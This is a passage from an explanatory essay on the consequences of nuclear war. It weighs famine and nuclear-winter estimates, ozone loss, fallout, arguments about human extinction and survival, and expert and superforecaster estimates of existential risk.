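The last row is the source of the often-repeated estimate, quoted in The Nation (2025), that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Most of the dead would be in countries that no bomb had hit. Robock and his colleagues now put the number at about 6 billion, roughly three in four people alive today.

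The estimate of 6 billion depends on these assumptions about what people would do:

- Countries stop trading food with each other.
- People eat the food in storage within the first several months.
- Nobody wastes any food.
- People eat half of all livestock in the first year, and then eat the crops that would have fed the other half.
- Each country gives the minimum healthy diet to as many people as it can, and everyone else starves.

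Some of these assumptions are very optimistic. No country has eliminated food waste, and a government that decided exactly who would eat and who would starve might fall. If people shared the food equally, more of them might die, because nobody would get enough. The estimate also leaves out the loss of fertiliser, seeds, transport, workers and public order, as well as fallout and ultraviolet radiation. Robock and his colleagues therefore think that current models probably understate the harm.

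The assumption about trade, by contrast, raises the estimate, because a country with a surplus keeps it while its neighbours starve. Some exporters would surely stop selling, as governments often do when food is short, and Florian Jehn and colleagues found in 2025 that trade could break down badly if the main exporters lost their own harvests. But a complete and permanent halt is the worst case. The estimate also allows for little adaptation, such as planting hardier crops or producing food in new ways. Researchers who study emergency food supplies think that rapid, large-scale action and international cooperation could prevent much of the famine, although nobody has tried anything like it.

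The assumed scale of the war is another reason for caution about the largest figure. The United States and Russia together deploy about 3,570 warheads, so they could not use 4,400 on cities without bringing some out of storage. The National Academies' largest war scenario puts only 400 in or next to cities. Many real warheads are more powerful than the 100 kilotons that Xia's group assumed, which partly offsets the smaller number. The 500 weapons assumed for a war between India and Pakistan are also more than the two countries have between them.

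But in the table, the famine doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of weapons used. The fourth war uses about a seventeenth as many weapons as the last and produces a quarter of the soot, yet it leaves almost 40 per cent as many people without food. If the method is roughly right, a war much smaller than the one behind the famous estimate could still cause the worst famine in history. But the smaller wars might cause no global famine if Reisner is right about how little soot would rise.

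Even in the last row, a minority of people still have food. Ellsberg's expectation that nearly everyone would starve goes well beyond this estimate. Whether a famine on this scale could lead to extinction is a separate question.

### What scientists made of the review

Robock and colleagues conclude from the National Academies' work that there is no longer any question that a nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, and that the remaining question is how to model them properly. They quote the committee's warning that such a war could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history", but the full sentence in the National Academies preface adds a condition: "if a large quantity of smoke is produced". The two sides have been arguing about the quantity of smoke since 2018.

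Ross considers the same document comprehensive but cautious, and notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible. At the launch, committee members said that only the larger wars would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that whether smaller wars did so would depend on the circumstances, as reported in Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This view of a war between India and Pakistan is more cautious than that of Robock and his colleagues.

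Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the work had made her realise how much the fuel on the ground and the rise of the smoke matter. Robock and his colleagues agree, and in a diagram of the whole chain they mark the behaviour of fuel and fire after an attack as a key unknown.

Experiments on how modern building materials burn would therefore probably do more to resolve the dispute than another climate simulation. But Robock and his colleagues report that the main American agencies do not fund research on these questions. The Defense Department's models cover blast and some fallout but not effects on the climate.

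Most of the new modelling concerns what happens after the smoke has risen. In 2025 Yook and colleagues reran the 5-teragram case with updated chemistry. In 2026 Ranjithkumar and colleagues simulated a nuclear war in Eastern Europe, including its fallout. Robock and his colleagues consider the climate results similar to their own. Cheryl Harrison's team published the output of its climate models so that researchers in other fields could study the effects on particular countries.

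Such studies can reveal problems that a global average hides. Some models predict that staple crops in the Nordic countries would fail almost completely for up to five years after a major war, and that fish catches would collapse, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Ports that are normally ice-free could freeze, so food might not get in even if another country was willing to sell it. One suggestion at the workshop was to buy more icebreakers. This would be sensible even for a government that doubted the models, because icebreakers are useful in ordinary winters.

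### Ozone

The ozone layer in the stratosphere blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Hot soot would heat the air around it by up to 80°C at some altitudes and speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions would destroy more. In 2021 Charles Bardeen and colleagues calculated that a war producing 150 teragrams of soot would remove up to 75 per cent of the world's ozone, that one producing 5 teragrams would remove about 25 per cent, and that recovery would take more than a decade. At first the smoke would block the ultraviolet radiation, so the danger would grow as the sky cleared. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses these simulations to study the effects on people's health.

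Scientists have measured ozone losses after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 and after the Australian fires, so there is little doubt that particles in the stratosphere can destroy ozone. The size of the loss after a war is much less certain. The National Academies committee noted that simulations with pure black carbon may overestimate the loss high in the stratosphere. These simulations also leave out reactions on organic smoke particles, which would increase the loss lower down.

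### Fallout

Congress had excluded fallout from the committee's work, and Solomon considers this a major limitation. The basic pattern of fallout is well known from nuclear tests. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, and the larger radioactive particles fall within hours, mostly downwind. Particles smaller than about a hundredth of a millimetre can stay in the air for more than a day, and the finest can spread around the world. After the atmospheric tests of the 1950s and early 1960s, scientists tracked radioactive strontium as it slowly left the stratosphere and settled on the ground.

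Those tests released hundreds of megatons, not vastly less than the 815 in the committee's largest war. They contaminated the whole world without killing most of its people, which is some evidence against Szilard's fear, at least for ordinary weapons. But the tests took place over many years, mostly far from cities. In the committee's largest war, all the explosions would happen within days or weeks, and more than half would be at or near the ground, where they produce the most local fallout. Fallout would therefore kill many people in and near the countries at war and ruin farmland that the famine estimates count as usable.

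### The United Nations panel

The United Nations last studied all these effects together in 1988, and in December 2024 its General Assembly voted to do so again. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries, including China, supported the proposal in a preliminary vote the month before, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* says the Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists to cover the climate, radiation, public health, farming and the world economy over periods from days to decades. They will report to the General Assembly in 2027.

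The panel's task is broader than the American committee's because it must include fallout. It may also bring together scientists who have so far argued mostly in journals. One member is Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. Dubey has worked on the laboratory's soot research and spoke to the National Academies committee in 2023. Ross reports that a committee member asked there about soot settling back to the ground, and Dubey went on to warn that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists needed to be "very even handed" about it.

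## Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone was "very much greater".

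If only deaths count, most people are right. In a world of 8 billion people, a war that killed 99 per cent would leave 80 million alive, and killing them too would raise the death toll by about 1 per cent. But Parfit also counted everyone who might live later. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Someone who thinks it is no loss if future people never exist can reject his conclusion without disputing any of the facts.

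Whether the name "doomsday machine" literally fits the existing arsenals depends on whether anyone would survive a nuclear war. Kahn's imaginary device would kill everyone, but even Ellsberg expects about 1 per cent of people to survive a war.

### Teller, Martin and the case for survivors

In November 1982 Edward Teller wrote in *Reader's Digest* about what he considered dangerous myths concerning nuclear weapons, arguing that the reality was grim enough and that exaggerating it would only paralyse people. That year he also told Ellsberg that hydrogen bombs could not kill more than a quarter of humanity, and newspapers reported his view that a nuclear war would leave more survivors than victims. McCahon (1982) agreed with Teller about the survivors in *Nuclear warfare*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, but preferred to say that up to half of the world's people "would be murdered by those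 fighting a nuclear war".

The physicist Frank von Hippel (1983) accused Teller of spreading myths of his own, including the idea that governments could easily reduce the effects of a nuclear war. He calculated that the American arsenal had about ten times the power needed to kill a third of the Soviet population and destroy three-quarters of Soviet industry. This is a good argument that the arsenal was strong enough to deter an attack, but it isn't evidence that a war would kill people in Brazil or New Zealand.

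Teller's support for a US nuclear buildup may have given him a reason to play down the danger, but Brian Martin, an Australian peace activist who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, also thought that most people would survive. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), he estimated that a war using most of the world's nuclear bombs would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mainly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union. Starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. About 4 billion people, nine-tenths of the population at the time, would survive, and the war would not physically affect most of them.

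Martin found no convincing scientific argument that a nuclear war could cause extinction. He also thought it highly misleading to talk of "overkill" as if governments could kill everyone on Earth. An arsenal may contain enough explosive power to kill the world's population several times over if everyone lived close to a target, but most people don't.

Martin suggested several reasons why so many people expected extinction. Believing that everyone will die gives people an excuse to do nothing, and may be less frightening than imagining one's own death while others live on. Activists exaggerate to make people act. People in rich Western countries may also mistake the destruction of their own societies for the end of humanity. Martin pointed out that a global nuclear war might kill fewer people than hunger had killed in the previous 50 or 100 years. These guesses about motives are plausible,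 but they don't show that the belief was false.

He published all this just before the first studies of nuclear winter. In *The global health effects of nuclear war*, published in December, Martin (1982) did allow that smoke might block 90 per cent or more of the sunlight over the middle of the northern hemisphere for a few months. But he expected the resulting famine mostly in countries that had been at war. If the recent estimates of 5 to 6 billion deaths from famine are right, his death toll was several times too low. His conclusion about extinction holds up better, because even under these estimates, about 2 billion people would still have food.

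By 1984 Martin was arguing that emphasising extinction could be bad politics however likely extinction was. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"*, the Australian atmospheric scientist Barrie Pittock (1984) objected that phrases like "doomsday beliefs" lumped together many different views that thoughtful people held. Pittock had a point, since a scientist can say that extinction is possible without predicting it.

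James Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, goes further than Martin and writes that there is "no credible scenario" in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the Earth. He describes several fears about how nuclear weapons might cause extinction. In 1942 physicists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), the last survivors wait in Melbourne for fallout to drift south. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) focused on the loss of the ozone layer. Each fear faded as scientists learned more, and Scouras thinks few scientists now consider nuclear winter an extinction threat.

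On the other hand, scientists took nearly four decades after Hiroshima to notice what smoke might do to the climate, so they may have missed something else.

A team at RAND, Kahn's old institute, recently examined nuclear war as part of a study of whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that it could not, because they considered people too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, as team member Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American. They tried to prove themselves wrong, but concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would probably leave some people alive, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*.

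### Groups of survivors

Most of these arguments are only about how many people would be alive after the war. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether the survivors could stay alive without modern farming, electricity or government.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | How likely is extinction? |
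|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or the climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez expects the population to keep falling after a nuclear winter begins, as people starve and fight over food. But she thinks leftover supplies would keep some of them alive for one to ten years. In that time they could learn to fish and to farm in the cold, and the climate would start to recover.

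Rodriguez estimates that continuing the species would take only 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of each sex. She gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million of whom descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But she thinks extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, mainly because bad harvests or natural disasters could wipe out groups that small.

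She supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose that survivors live in *n* separate groups, each with a probability *q* of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is *qⁿ*. Rodriguez deliberately chooses a very pessimistic value of 99 per cent for *q*. The table applies her method to the 80 million survivors in Parfit's example.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
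|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,100 |
| 1 million | 80 | 45% |
| 10 million | 8 | 92% |

The alarming figures in the last two rows depend on assuming a 99 per cent chance that a group the size of a large city or a small country would leave no survivors, which Rodriguez finds implausible.

The main weakness of Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that each group of survivors would live or die independently of the others. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that kills every group at once, the chance of extinction is at least 2 per cent, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that survivors would share the same cold climate, and perhaps the same shock and distrust of strangers, and she warns that her calculation underestimates the risk to the extent that the groups' fates are linked. The calculation is a good argument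 against extinction by many separate local misfortunes, but it can't rule out extinction from a single worldwide cause.

There are discouraging historical examples too. The members of the nineteenth-century Franklin expedition died because they didn't know how to hunt in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for generations. The Burke and Wills expedition failed for similar reasons in Australia, in a much milder climate. Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. Their skills would help a great deal, although many of them learned to grow crops in a climate that would no longer exist.

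Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She spent two to three hours researching whether people could farm during a nuclear winter and one to two hours on whether they would destroy each other, so her conclusions are more like informed guesses than the results of a long study.

### Southern refuges

Most nuclear targets are in the northern hemisphere, which would also cool the most. According to Rodriguez, models of a war between the United States and Russia suggest that temperatures would fall by 10 to 30°C in the north but by only 5 to 10°C in the south. She thinks people could probably still farm in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and central Africa.

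Fallout would also be less of a threat there. An older study estimated that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30 per cent of the northern hemisphere's land lethal to any adult in the area. Rodriguez scales this down to 7.5 per cent for today's Russian and American arsenals, which she puts at about 2,500 megatons, though she admits the method is naive. Abandoned nuclear power stations might also melt down, but Australia has only one reactor.

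Australia and New Zealand together have about 33 million people. Even if everyone else died, that would be about 400 times the 80,000 survivors at which Rodriguez begins to think extinction might be more likely than not.

Life in New Zealand would still be hard after a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. The Press' *‘Chops, spuds for survivors’* (1986) reported that people there would have food, but that epidemics could kill half the population, and that diabetics and others who depended on imported medicines would probably die. A disaster on that scale today would leave more than 2 million New Zealanders alive.

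The argument also assumes that nobody attacks the refuges. Martin listed Australasia, Africa and South America among the places that a war would leave relatively unscathed, unless they were attacked. A country that was safe only because it was far from the fighting could become a target in a different or later war.

### How the case for survival could be wrong

Nobody can test a model of nuclear winter on a real nuclear war, which limits how confident anyone should be about survival. Suppose an analyst calculates that a full-scale war has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, but is only 99 per cent sure that the reasoning is sound. If the chance would be 10 per cent were the reasoning seriously wrong, the overall chance is about 1 per cent of 10 per cent, or one in a thousand. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of error. Errors could also make the danger look greater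 than it is, since fires might produce much less high-altitude soot than the famine estimates assume.

Several disasters could also happen together. Martin noted that people weakened by hunger or radiation would be more likely to die of disease, although he expected this mainly in heavily bombed areas. Rodriguez's worst case combines nuclear and biological weapons. Cold may spare some regions, but an infectious disease could reach people who had escaped everything else. She thinks survivors would travel too little to spread the disease everywhere. But they might avoid strangers for fear of infection, and so remain in groups too small to last.

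The survivors of a nuclear war might fight another war. In one of Martin's scenarios, a global war kills 200 million people, harsh governments take over in the countries that escaped, and the world moves towards "an even more devastating World War IV". Rodriguez doubts that survivors could wipe each other out with conventional weapons, because too many people would be left. She is more worried about nuclear weapons if only one region, such as Australia, were still habitable. One group might attack another without realising that the fallout, or further cooling, would make the whole region uninhabitable.

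Arsenals might also grow. Present stockpiles are about a sixth of their Cold War peak, and evidence that people would survive a war with 12,000 warheads doesn't show that they would survive one with 70,000. In 2022, forecasters with good track records expected about 13,500 warheads in 2040, about a tenth more than now, but that was before the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals expired. A government that built Szilard's kind of bomb could also increase the danger without adding many warheads.

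These replies show that Scouras's claim of "no credible scenario" is too strong, especially for future wars fought with weapons that don't exist yet, but they don't show that extinction is likely.

### Survival without recovery

Scouras says that nuclear war is not an existential risk, but he argues only that it wouldn't cause extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable for its purposes. But a collapse from which the survivors' descendants never recovered would be an existential catastrophe too. Scouras thinks a nuclear war might set civilisation back by centuries, which would be terrible but not permanent.

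Parfit's comparison also depends on whether survivors could rebuild. On his view, a war that kills 99 per cent of people is far better than extinction because the survivors have a future. If they could never rebuild, much of the difference would disappear.

In 1982 Physicians for Social Responsibility, an antinuclear group, said that recovery from a nuclear war "would be impossible", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Debating Doomsday*. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which planned American civil defence, replied that years of research had found "no insuperable barrier to recovery". Both claims go beyond the evidence. Survivors might be able to rebuild the hospitals and factories they lost, but the agency's failure to find a barrier doesn't show that they would.

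In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez argued that as few as 300 survivors could eventually restore the world's population, and she recommended preserving knowledge and supplies to help them. Restoring industry would be harder. Her written analysis leaves out two ways survivors might still fail: a second catastrophe, and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction.

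A small risk adds up over such a long period. If a stagnant society of a few million people has a 1 per cent chance of dying out each century, the chance that it will have died out after 10,000 years is about 63 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a century, it is about 10 per cent. Both rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that people never recover enough to protect themselves. But it shows that a society could survive the first few decades and still die out later.

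Very few people have tried to quantify the long-term damage. A comment on the online post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* cites two models from 2022, in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of humanity's long-term future by 24 per cent and 7 per cent respectively. The commenter thinks both figures are too high, but still expects such a war to increase the risk of extinction significantly by indirect routes. If the chance of everyone dying is as small as Rodriguez believes, even the lower figure would mean that collapse adds more to the existential risk than immediate extinction does.

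### Multiplying the chances

People usually estimate the probability of extinction in three steps. They start with the chance of a nuclear war in some period, multiply it by the chance that such a war escalates to a full-scale exchange, and multiply the result by the chance that a full-scale exchange kills everyone:

*P*(extinction) = *P*(war) × *P*(full escalation, given war) × *P*(extinction, given full escalation)

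In an invented example, the chance of nuclear war this century is 20 per cent, the chance that it escalates fully is 25 per cent, and the chance that a fully escalated war causes extinction is 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction, or 1 in 2,000. Someone who triples all three numbers gets 1.35 per cent, and someone who divides each by three gets about 0.002 per cent. Moderate disagreement at each step therefore produces estimates that differ by a factor of more than 700.

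Forecasts for the early steps vary widely. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent. The group thought an accident or false alarm was the most likely cause.

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment brought together 36 forecasters and specialists to study escalation in detail. The results appear in Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*. Each imaginary crisis was set in 2029, began with 25 deaths, and involved the United States and either China, Russia or North Korea. The participants estimated the chance that it would pass each of five further thresholds:

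1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

A 10 per cent chance at each step gives 1 in 100,000 for the whole sequence, and a 1 per cent chance at each step gives 1 in 10 billion. Participants could also include routes that skipped steps. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once every second, one participant's estimates would imply an all-out war after about 11 seconds, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

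The participants also disagreed about how a war would escalate. Each typically gave one route about a 70 to 75 per cent chance of being the one that led to an attack on an American state, but for every crisis they chose, between them, at least five different routes as the most likely. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop early than to escalate fully, whereas Ellsberg thought a limited war between the United States and Russia very unlikely.

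Even the last threshold in this exercise falls far short of extinction, since a single nuclear explosion over Alaska would meet it. To estimate the chance of extinction, the participants would also have had to judge how many cities would burn and who could survive the aftermath.

### What forecasters have said

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war by 2120. His figure includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

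The largest attempt to forecast extinction itself was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events over short periods, and 80 experts in various fields. They made forecasts alone, debated them in teams, and could then revise them. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10 per cent of the population within five years as a catastrophe.

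Humanity would count as extinct under this definition even if 4,000 people were left, although Rodriguez thinks a few hundred could be enough to continue the species. The forecasts should therefore be slightly higher than forecasts of every person dying.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one. The last column shows the chance of extinction divided by the chance of a catastrophe.

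| Group | Nuclear catastrophe | Extinction from nuclear weapons | Implied chance of extinction, given a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | About 2% |
| Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | About 7% |

The experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a catastrophe and more than seven times theirs for extinction, though dividing medians is only a rough way to compare the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war.

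The institute compared these results with several earlier estimates. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had put the chance of an "infinite impact" from nuclear war by 2115 at 0.005 per cent. A survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford had given a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, and Michael Aird had calculated a median of 1.58 per cent for the nuclear contribution to all existential risk by the same year. The highest estimate is more than 300 times the lowest. The estimates cover different outcomes, but that can't explain the whole gap. Ord's figure for any existential catastrophe, for example, is lower than the tournament experts' figure for extinction alone.

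*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent. Nuclear weapons accounted for less than a tenth of that risk.

More recent forecasts concern smaller disasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, while a sample of the American public said 10 per cent. Ten million people are about one in 800 of those alive today, so these forecasts provide almost no direct evidence about the risk of extinction.

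Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) announced a talk on an article with the same medians of 5 and 1 per cent. It describes the same kind of two-part survey and doesn't appear to be independent confirmation. The survey's respondents thought a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, one of the steps Ellsberg wanted, was relatively unimportant for reducing the risk.

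### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Forecasters normally begin by asking how often something has happened before, and this starting point alone can change a forecast by a factor of ten or more. Nuclear weapons have never killed a tenth of humanity, so many of the tournament's participants started from zero. A common statistical rule puts the upper limit on the yearly chance of an event that hasn't happened in 77 years at about 3 divided by 77, or 4 per cent. Others started with the use of nuclear weapons in war, and counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event or two. One event in 77 years is 1.3 per cent a year, which would make the chance of at least one more by 2100 about 64 per cent.

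A forecast also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. In an online discussion of nuclear forecasts, Peter and Josh criticised the habit of starting with equal chances for every outcome. If a war in Ukraine could either stay contained or spread around the world, each outcome gets 50 per cent. If "contained" is split into six separate outcomes, such as containment on one battlefield or within one region, the chance of a world war falls to one in seven, even though nothing about the war has changed.

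Near misses don't settle the matter either. Participants with higher forecasts gave more weight to false alarms and crises, but they had to decide which incidents counted and how close each had come to war. Even people who handled the same crisis can disagree about how likely war was. Scouras recounts that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 1 in 3 and 1 in 2. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said it had been no more than 1 in 100. When they made these estimates, neither man knew how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo.

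The participants' largest disagreement about extinction was over nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several suspected that scientists who campaigned for arms control had exaggerated the danger. Those who doubted extinction pointed to people in the Arctic and on remote Pacific islands, whom nobody would have reason to bomb.

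A good forecasting record is little help here, because superforecasters earned theirs on questions that could be answered within a few years. The tournament offers prizes for accuracy on its questions about 2024 and 2030, but it cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. There were also only 13 nuclear experts. In the later survey, most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

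Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the tournament's forecasts are probably the best in the world, because many informed people made them after long discussion. Clancy was writing about biological disasters, but the argument applies equally to nuclear ones. It supports using the forecasts when a decision can't wait for better evidence. They are still judgments, though, and the median doesn't show how widely the participants disagreed.

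Forecasts may be more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if governments adopted six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis and regular reviews to prevent accidental launches. The median expert thought this would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half, and the median superforecaster by 42 per cent. These proportions are similar, but the two groups would still disagree about how much the policies were worth, because the experts put the initial risk at 5 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent.
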